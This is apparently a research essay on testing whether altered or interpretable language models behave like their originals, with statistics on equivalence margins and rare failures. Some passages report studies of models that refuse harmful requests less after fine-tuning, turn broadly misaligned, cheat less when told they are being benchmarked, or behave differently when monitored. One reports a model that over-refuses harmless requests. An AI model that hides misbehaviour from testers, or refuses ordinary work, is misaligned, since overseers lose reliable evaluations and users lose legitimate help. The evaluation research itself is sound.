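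Long generated answers need a separate test because each token the model chooses becomes part of its input, so errors can build up. A loss test doesn't measure this buildup, because the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, regardless of its earlier predictions.

Changes in refusals and other safety behaviour barely affect the average loss. Suppose one in 1,000 replies in a test set is a refusal, each reply has 200 tokens, and an alteration raises the loss by 5 nats on the first token of every refusal. The model may now comply with most of those requests, but its average loss has risen by only 5/200,000 = 0.000025 nats. A margin of 0.02 nats is 800 times larger than that increase.

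### Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals

Many alterations involve fine-tuning, which can by itself change which requests a model refuses. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave early evidence of this from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Both became less safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the decline in safety varied between categories of harm.

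Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, for 200 steps on 1,600 examples. The training data were harmless and came from three collections of general instructions, one of school mathematics and one of medical exam questions. The researchers then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used two other language models to judge whether it complied.

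In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34 to 59 per cent after LoRA training on general instructions. After training on mathematics or medical questions, it complied with 1.4 per cent or less. But the same mathematics data raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B, so researchers can't assume that narrow, technical training data are safe. Compliance varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

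Many of the fine-tuned models refused less, but the paper's main text gives no capability scores, so it does not show whether ordinary tests would have detected the change. One internal measurement would have missed it. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations at the end of a request, and it separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every fine-tuned version.

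Counting only refusals is also too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how toxic a model's answers were when it did not refuse. A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on Dolly produced a death threat about voting, which the original model did not do. A study of safety behaviour therefore needs to measure at least how often the model refuses and how harmful its other answers are.

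### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, sometimes arguing for eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered beforehand. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

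Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked capability alongside misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested the 104 results on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. They expressed each shift as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

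shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Capability was the average score on tests of science knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. In six of the eight models, this score changed by at most 1.7 points, averaged over the datasets. Llama-3.3-70B lost 1.7 points, while its average shift towards misbehaviour was 0.31. Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3 points, while its shift on deception was 0.59. A team that tested only capability, with a margin of 2 points, could have declared such models equivalent to their originals.

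The same experiment shows why generated answers need separate tests. Qwen3-8B's capability score rose by 1.0 point, but the share of its answers that the judges found coherent fell by 26.5 points. The choice of questions also mattered. On the eight questions from 2025, the models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.00, although their average shift on discrimination was 0.18.

Such side effects are not inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training earlier usually prevented it while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their figures don't show how much the results vary between seeds.

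None of these studies altered a model to make it interpretable. The training data for emergent misalignment mostly contain deliberately bad answers, which nobody would use to repair a model after removing a component. The work on refusals is a closer comparison, because a few hundred training steps on harmless data weakened them. This is a reason to test refusals after altering a chat model, but it doesn't show whether or how much they will change.

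### Refusals after an interpretability alteration

The layer-normalization work can't provide that estimate, because GPT-2 never learned to refuse. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test by inserting a new module into the middle of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. The module contains a single "safety bit" that a person can read or set by hand. The model should help when the bit is 1 and refuse when it is 0. They also trained a control model, without the module, on the same 9,000 helpful answers.

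| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned control | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 94.8% | 84.8% | 32.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 42.0% | 55.0% | 99.5% |
| MMLU | 46.2% | 45.6% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K | 36.1% | 33.6% | 24.0% |

The first two rows come from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests, and the model set its own bit for them. For the other two rows, the bit was set to 1. The researchers intended the rise in refusals to 99.5 per cent, but the fall in harmless requests answered is a side effect. For example, the altered model refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", apparently because of the word "kill".

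Fine-tuning alone also moved both figures by 10 points or more. Here it made the model refuse more, whereas in the study by Cao and colleagues it usually made models refuse less. A one-sided test for weaker refusals would have missed the increase.

With the bit set to 1 by hand, the altered model answered 95.2 per cent of harmless requests and refused 39.0 per cent of harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the alteration preserved the original's behaviour with this setting. The figures are close to the original's, but 200 harmful requests are too few to rule out a sizeable change in refusals. If the two refusal rates are treated as independent, the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from 11 points lower to 5 points higher.

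*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the loss recovered on harmful requests in chat format. These inputs are more relevant than web text, but loss on a harmful request still doesn't show whether the model would refuse it.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose an altered model produces no harmful answers in n independent trials. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This equals 5% when np = ln 20, which is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

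Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to collections of harmful requests. The table extends that paper's calculations.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
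|---|---|---|
| 313 (the StrongREJECT test) | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 (the AdvBench test) | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Practically zero |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one failure.

Two models can both show zero failures in testing and still have very different failure rates. If the original fails once in a million trials, an altered model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail once in 1,000, a thousand times as often. The researchers also cannot show that the altered model has become safer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact interval has a lower limit of zero until failures appear in the sample.

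The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. If researchers draw 300,000 answers to one request, they have bounded the failure rate only for that request. Some published results can't be converted into a bound at all. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a rate of 0 per cent, reported without the number of trials or the rounding rule, does not even establish that there were no failures.

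### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Testing each request once can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models the 313 StrongREJECT requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When they instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests.

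Their cheaper alternative is importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusal less likely, and sampled answers from that version. Then they weighted each harmful answer x by how much less likely the real model was to write it:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] h(x)

Here k is the number of samples, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the answer under the real and unsafe models, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe model gives harmful answers half the time, and the real model once in 10,000. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe model will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000, so the formula gives (250 × 1/5,000)/500 = 1/10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the real model would most likely produce no harmful ones.

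The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works only if the unsafe version readily produces the kinds of failure the real model is prone to. If an alteration created a new kind of failure that the added vector does not bring out, a few hundred samples would probably not include it, and the estimate would be too low. Researchers comparing two models should therefore build an unsafe version of each and check some estimates by brute force.

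Even an exact failure rate for one request is a poor guide to the rates for similar requests, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, to predict the average and worst failure rates among requests they had not tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts for whole deployments. Both methods need test requests that resemble those in real use, and the 2025 paper suggests drawing them from past usage. For an altered model, they could come from the original model's logs.

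### Could the test have detected a difference?

A study can also test the right behaviour but be unable to detect a change in it. Although noise makes an equivalence test harder to pass, mistakes that make the two sets of results more similar make the test easier to pass.

Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial in which a faulty procedure gives the new drug to half of each group and the old drug to the other half. The groups will have similar results however bad the new drug is. If a fraction m of the results in each group come from the other group's treatment, the expected difference shrinks to 1 − 2m times the true one. Attributing 10 per cent of each of two models' answers to the other model would therefore shrink the expected difference between them by a fifth.

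A test that is too hard has a similar effect. Suppose the original model knows the answers to 2 per cent of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, for an expected accuracy of 26.5 per cent. An altered model that has lost all this knowledge would score 25 per cent. With enough questions, the altered model would pass as equivalent at a margin of 2 points.

Assay sensitivity is the ability to detect a difference that matters. *When can Non-Inferiority Trials Establish Efficacy?* (Brennan, 2016) quotes the FDA's guidance on non-inferiority, which defines it as "the ability to have shown a difference from placebo of a specified size". If the established drug did nothing in a trial, a new drug that performs just as well may also do nothing. Adding a placebo group, where that is ethical, shows whether the trial could distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one.

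Any comparison of models can include a positive control, a deliberately degraded copy of the original that the tests must flag. The damage should be not much larger than the margin, because a badly damaged copy would show only that the tests can detect large changes. For loss, researchers could add random noise to the weights until the loss has risen by twice the margin. For refusals, they could fine-tune a copy of a chat model on 1,600 Alpaca examples, since this raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues carried out on seven models.

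The tests have to show that the degraded copy is different, and not merely fail to show that it is equivalent.

Positive controls also help to explain a surprising null result. In the emergent-misalignment experiment, the misbehaviour rate of Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. The same prompts had revealed large changes in other models, so the test could detect such changes. Domingues and colleagues also confirmed that the test used the fine-tuned weights. They suspect that the training had little effect because it reached the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

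### Endpoints that training has already optimized

An endpoint is weak evidence if the training process aimed at it, as with the loss limit for the sparse-attention models.

The safety-bit model shows that results on the task a model was trained for can differ greatly from results on a related one. Its classifier separated safe from unsafe requests almost perfectly on held-out requests from the same sources as the training data. But on XSTest, where many harmless requests contain alarming words, the model answered fewer than a third of the harmless ones. Across three collections of harmful requests and four styles of attack, attacks succeeded an average of 24 per cent of the time on the original model and about 2 per cent on the safety-bit model. On one collection, however, attacks that added a string of extra text to each request succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent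 for the fine-tuned control. The abstract's range of 0 to 0.7 per cent leaves out that collection.

Researchers should therefore hold back whole endpoints, not just some examples of the same kind, and use them neither in training nor in choosing between versions of the alteration. If they adjust the alteration after seeing a poor score on a reserved endpoint, they have begun to optimize for that endpoint and need a new one for the final comparison.

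### Models that recognize a test

Recent models also complicate testing because they may notice that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that advanced models are getting harder to oversee. The institute found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

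Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can greatly change its behaviour. In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added one line stating that the environment was a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

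If an alteration changes how readily a model recognizes a test, the original and altered models could behave the same during testing but differently in use, or the reverse. Researchers who alter a recent chat model can check for this by running both models with and without such a line, and by including requests from real conversations that contain no sign of a test.

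## Whether an explanation of the altered model holds for the original

If an altered model is used to explain the original, it has to work like the original internally as well as produce the same outputs. Otherwise a correct explanation of the altered model may be false of the original. Matching outputs may be enough if the altered model is only meant to replace the original.

A difference in mechanism may show up only on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the attention mechanism, for instance by keeping only four dimensions of the vectors that determine which earlier positions it reads. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model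 made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

Another simplification let each position read from only one earlier position. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the simplified model did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. Researchers would have underestimated the original's accuracy if they had trusted the first simplification, and overestimated it if they had trusted the second.

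### What changed inside GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing layer normalization from GPT-2 makes two common interpretability tools more accurate. The first, direct logit attribution, estimates how much each component contributes to the score of a token. Every component adds its output to a shared vector, which the model normalizes at the end and converts to scores. The method divides each component's output by the final vector's standard deviation, as if the standard deviation would stay the same without that component.

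Suppose the final list is (3, −3), and one component contributed (1, −1) of it. The standard deviation is 3, so the normalized list is (1, −1), and the method attributes a third of that to the component. But removing the component wouldn't change the normalized list, because the remaining (2, −2) also normalizes to (1, −1).

For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect (95% interval 30 to 66 per cent), and for the fine-tuned control it was 58 per cent. Without layer normalization it was exactly zero, which follows algebraically because the divisor no longer depends on the component.

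However, the exact result applies to the altered model. If the divisor is always 3, removing the component in the example changes the list from (1, −1) to (0.67, −0.67). The component now has an effect that it did not have in the original, so an exact attribution in one model can be wrong for the other. Baroni and colleagues measured the method's error within each model. To find out whether the method's results also hold for the original, researchers would have to compare each head's true effect in the two models.

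Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to see how the output changes. The second tool, attribution patching, estimates the result from gradients, which takes far fewer runs. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had called layer normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this method. But when Baroni and colleagues tried it on 480 sentences of the "John and Mary" kind, its estimates were no more accurate in the altered model than in the control. The error probably comes from parts of the network other than layer normalization.

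Removing normalization also changed how the model processes the first token of a text. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector for that token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the altered model it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 per cent. The altered model is therefore unsuitable for studying why GPT-2 attends so much to the first token.

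### The confidence neurons

A few neurons in GPT-2's last layer appear to regulate how confident the model is. They directly raise or lower the scores of all tokens by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. But their output also increases the standard deviation that the final normalization divides by, which shrinks the differences between scores. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first would get a probability of 88 per cent, and halving the scores would reduce it to 73 per cent.

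Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium and fixed each one at its average activation. This raised the loss in the original model. The effect was much weaker in the control and disappeared in the model without layer normalization, where the divisor is constant and these neurons therefore cannot change the model's confidence.

A researcher who used the altered model as a stand-in would conclude that these neurons do nothing, which is false of GPT-2. The altered model also has a larger calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy), at 0.034 compared with about 0.019 for the original. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues doubt that the three neurons explain all of the overconfidence.

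In the same experiment, the neurons stopped working when normalization was removed, which supported an earlier theory that they act through normalization in the original model. Altering a model can therefore be a useful experiment on the original even where the altered model is a poor stand-in.

A possible compromise is to keep only the final normalization. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* reports that GPT-2 models with only this layer have losses in the same range as those with no normalization. Keeping the layer should let the confidence neurons go on working, but it would also bring back the error in direct logit attribution, because the neurons and the error both depend on the final standard deviation.

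### Sparse models and the bridges to dense ones

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their weight-sparse transformers from scratch on Python code, so these models have no original. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

To find out how a model performs a task, researchers searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected units) that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss. One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark, has 12 units and 9 connections. In this circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention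 head copies the type to the end of the string.

Some findings about sparse models may also apply to dense models. One sparse model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the dense models use the same mechanism, although models with different mechanisms can share a weakness.

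Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges" to a particular dense model. Before each attention and feed-forward block, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. One part of the training loss penalizes inaccurate translations. Two more parts use hybrid passes, in which one model processes the text up to some block and the other finishes the job:

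dense to sparse: Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(hᵢ)))

sparse to dense: Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(kᵢ)))

Here y is the dense model's normal output distribution, and hᵢ and kᵢ are the dense and sparse activations before block i. The encoder is fᵢ, the decoder is gᵢ, and Sᵢ and Dᵢ are the sparse and dense models from block i onwards. The loss is low only if the hybrids' predictions are close to the dense model's.

This is a stronger requirement than matching final outputs, because the models' intermediate states must be interchangeable at every block. The models can still differ. Training covers only mixtures with a single switch between sparse and dense blocks, which are fewer than 20 of the 256 possible in a four-layer model with eight blocks. Two blocks can also turn the same input into the same output by different steps.

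The published results consist of two examples. In the first, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a signal that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions moved in the expected direction, but less steeply.

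Both results suggest that the dense model uses the information the bridge carries across, but they do not show that it uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues picked the signals by hand and call the results preliminary. The method is also hard to scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still calls it challenging to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

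### Circuits that the full model does not use

Even within a single sparse model, a circuit can misrepresent how the model works. A researcher who replicated the work using models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found serious problems with the pruning that extracts them.

In one test, the circuit had to do a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

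Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89 per cent of mixed-gender sentences and 81 per cent of same-gender ones, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

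Layer normalization caused part of the problem. Pruning removes most of the signal, and the final normalization then magnifies what is left. When the researcher held the normalization divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from the larger of two models also did better on same-gender sentences, but circuits from the smaller model did worse.

These findings count against the pruning method, but the researcher did not present them as evidence against sparse training. In defense of the original work, the replication set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also checked that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those units, but not that they do the same job in the full model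 as in the circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, under which researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant unit's activation with its value on any other text. Another proposed remedy is to delete random or adversarially chosen sets of units, so that pruning can't pick deletions whose errors happen to cancel.

A method that needs no pruning gives better evidence for sparse training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. If the rule is good, the first restoration recovers most of the lost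 performance and the second recovers little.

On text not used to write the rules, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. Those two models had different training data. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand, though most still have no short description that works.

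### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models solve a task by the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They make variants of each model by changing components that the task doesn't use, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's.

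If models A and B use the same algorithm, A should resemble B about as often as it resembles its own variant. If the algorithms differ, A's own variant should nearly always be closer. Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. With n rounds, and s comparisons in which the model's own variant was closer (or tied), the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

For example, if a model's own variant is closer in 17 of 20 comparisons, the score is 1 − |17/10 − 1| = 0.3. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

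Sun and Toneva checked the score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished them. But the score was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

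On the "John and Mary" task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

The same test could compare GPT-2 with its version without layer normalization. Comparing GPT-2 with the fine-tuned control as well would show how much of any difference comes from the extra training. But the researchers would first need to know which components matter in each model. If they identified those components with an unreliable pruning method, the variants might not preserve the algorithm, and the score would mean little. Even a high score would apply only to the task they tested.

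### Using the interpretable model itself

Some developers avoid the problem by making no claim about another model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They argue that two equally accurate models can work in entirely different ways, so it is better to build the explanation into the model that people will use.

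Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before its output. Each token's score is a sum of contributions from over 33,000 named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones that the model learned for itself, and a remainder. The sum is exact, so each concept's contribution doesn't have to be estimated. However, the sum doesn't show how the earlier layers determined which concepts were present, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim total transparency. They report that concepts account for 88 per cent of the scores' total magnitude after the second stage of training, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts.

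To measure how much the concept layer worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They describe the effect as a "small, fixed" offset in the scaling exponents. For ordinary next-token models, the best achievable loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. These exponents suggest that the layer increases loss by less as models grow, but they probably exaggerate the improvement, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, because the layer made up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models, against 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The results are good evidence that the increase in loss does not grow over the range tested, but weaker evidence of how large it is at 8 billion parameters.

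The benchmark results compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers:

| Version | Steerling-8B | Range of the other models | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 | 57.8 |
| After instruction tuning, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 | 45.4 |

Madsen and colleagues, who used 2 to 16 times less compute, call the base model competitive because it scores within about 10 per cent of the other models' average. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the shortfall is 26 per cent, though the two figures come from different sets of benchmarks and are not strictly comparable. The other models also had different training data, and most of their scores come from their developers' own reports. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much the concept layer itself lowers scores. Measuring that would require a second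 8-billion-parameter model with the same training and no concept layer.

Calling a model "competitive" is still a claim of non-inferiority, so it needs a margin fixed beforehand, just as a claim about an altered model does. Users of Steerling-8B have the advantage of needing to show only that it is good enough for their purpose. But studying Steerling-8B can't explain the mistakes of a model that people already use, so anyone who needs that explanation still has to study that model itself or show that a stand-in works the same way.

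## A worked equivalence study of an altered language model

This section follows an invented study from its protocol to its verdict. A team has removed layer normalization from an English-language chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 XL, and repaired the damage by fine-tuning. The team wants to release the altered model as a substitute for the original and to claim that the two behave the same. The claim covers only outputs, so proving it would not show that an explanation of one model holds for the other.

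### What the team decides in advance

Before scoring anything, the team publishes a dated protocol with four endpoints. The team will claim "same behaviour" only if the altered model passes all four.

| Endpoint | Test items | The altered model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2,000 documents of English web text | The 90% interval for the mean difference lies within ±0.02 nats |
| Accuracy | 4,000 general-knowledge questions | The 90% interval for the net change lies within ±2 points |
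| Rare failures | 10,000 documents of mixed text, including code, tables and logs | The 95% upper bound on the share whose loss rises by more than 1 nat is below 0.1%, and no document's loss rises by more than 10 nats |
| Refusals | 1,000 harmful requests | The 95% lower bound on the net change is above −2 points |

Each margin has a stated reason. At a loss of 2.5 nats, for example, a rise of 0.02 has the same effect as wasting about 15 per cent of the training compute. The margin for refusals is one-sided, because refusing more harmful requests does no harm. It is also generous, because a fall of 2 points in refusals would raise compliance with these requests from about 3 per cent in the original model to about 5 per cent. No endpoint measures wrongful refusals of harmless requests, so the claim of equivalence can't cover them.

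The original is the reference for every verdict. A fine-tuned control helps explain differences but can't change a verdict. The team also prepares positive controls, which are copies of the original damaged by about twice the margin. In another copy, the team folds the layer-normalization gains into the neighbouring weights. This copy computes the same function as the original, so any difference beyond rounding would reveal a mistake in the testing.

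The protocol also fixes the settings, because some settings can hide a change in behavior. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model declined chances to gain resources or influence about as often as a control trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined them 30 percentage points less often. The invented model has no reasoning mode, but a model with one needs to be tested with it on and off. Kaplan also found that results for one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the team runs all its models on the same server.

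The team calculates the number of questions it needs using a churn of 10 per cent, taken from a pilot. The paired formula gives about 2,140 questions if accuracy has not changed at all. The team uses 4,000 so that a small real decline in accuracy is unlikely to make the test fail.

Under the stopping rule, testing ends after each model has gone through every item once. If the team could draw a fresh sample after a failure and count a pass on either sample, a true difference exactly as large as the margin would pass almost 10 per cent of the time instead of 5.

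### Why tokens are not the units

The loss test uses 2,000 documents containing about 2 million tokens. The team counts each document, rather than each token, as one observation because tokens in the same document share a topic, an author and a format. If the altered model predicts legal contracts badly, it will do so throughout a contract, so scoring more of that contract reveals little about other documents.

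*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the usual correction, which comes from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of tokens per document, and ρ is the correlation between the differences in loss at two tokens of the same document. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 51, so 2 million tokens carry about as much information as 39,000 independent ones.

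Treating tokens rather than documents as independent samples can reverse the result of an equivalence test. In the earlier example with 200 documents, the 90% interval of −0.006 to 0.030 did not show equivalence. If the researchers had treated the 200,000 tokens as independent, the interval would have narrowed to 0.010 to 0.014, and the model would have passed.

Questions and requests can have the same problem. The evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) has 17,942 rows, all variations on nine sentences. A model that has learned one sentence has learned all its variations, so an interval calculated from the rows would be far too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single unit. In the invented study, the team takes at most one document from any website and includes no paraphrases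 among its 1,000 requests.

### How many training runs

For a claim about the *method*, the team must also repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds, and the training run becomes the unit. Knopov and Shvai divide the variance of a run's score into two parts:

variance = σ² + v

The first part, σ², is the variation between runs, and v is the noise from the choice of test items. A larger test reduces only v. In the simulations where seeds mattered most, 95% intervals based on test items alone contained the true difference between methods only about 53% of the time, however many runs the researchers averaged.

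Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs of each method, even when their formula gives a smaller number. The formula uses an estimate of the variance between runs, and estimates from small pilots are often too low. When they planned studies from pilots of five runs per method, the studies showed equivalence 60 to 66 per cent of the time instead of the intended 80. Using the upper 80 per cent confidence bound on the pilot's variance raised this to 78 to 80 per cent, but required about 50 per cent more runs. They also advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test.

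The team fine-tunes five altered models and five controls. It names the first altered run in advance as the one it will release, so that it can't pick the luckiest. On the 2,000 documents, the altered models' losses average 0.012 nats above the original's, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The t cut-off for five runs is 2.13, which gives a 90% interval of 0.007 to 0.017. This interval accounts for variation between seeds only, and including variation between documents widens it to roughly 0.005 to 0.019, still inside the margin.

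Averages over a few runs can miss occasional outright failures. If a method failed in one run in 20, five runs would include no failure 77 per cent of the time. Knopov and Shvai treat the failure rate as a separate quantity to estimate, and five successes provide little evidence about it. The team runs the other three tests only on the released model, so those results don't support a claim about the method.

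### Checking the tests

In a study of compression, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) sampled an unaltered model twice on each of 220 prompts and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 7. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so their average ratings should match. They differed by 0.05 points (95% interval for the difference −0.18 to 0.08).

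The study also included, as a check, a faster way of generating text that provably leaves the output distribution unchanged. During development, this check exposed two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality. For a second model, the check gave −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01), a small but nonzero result that Jerry Kaplan could not fully explain.

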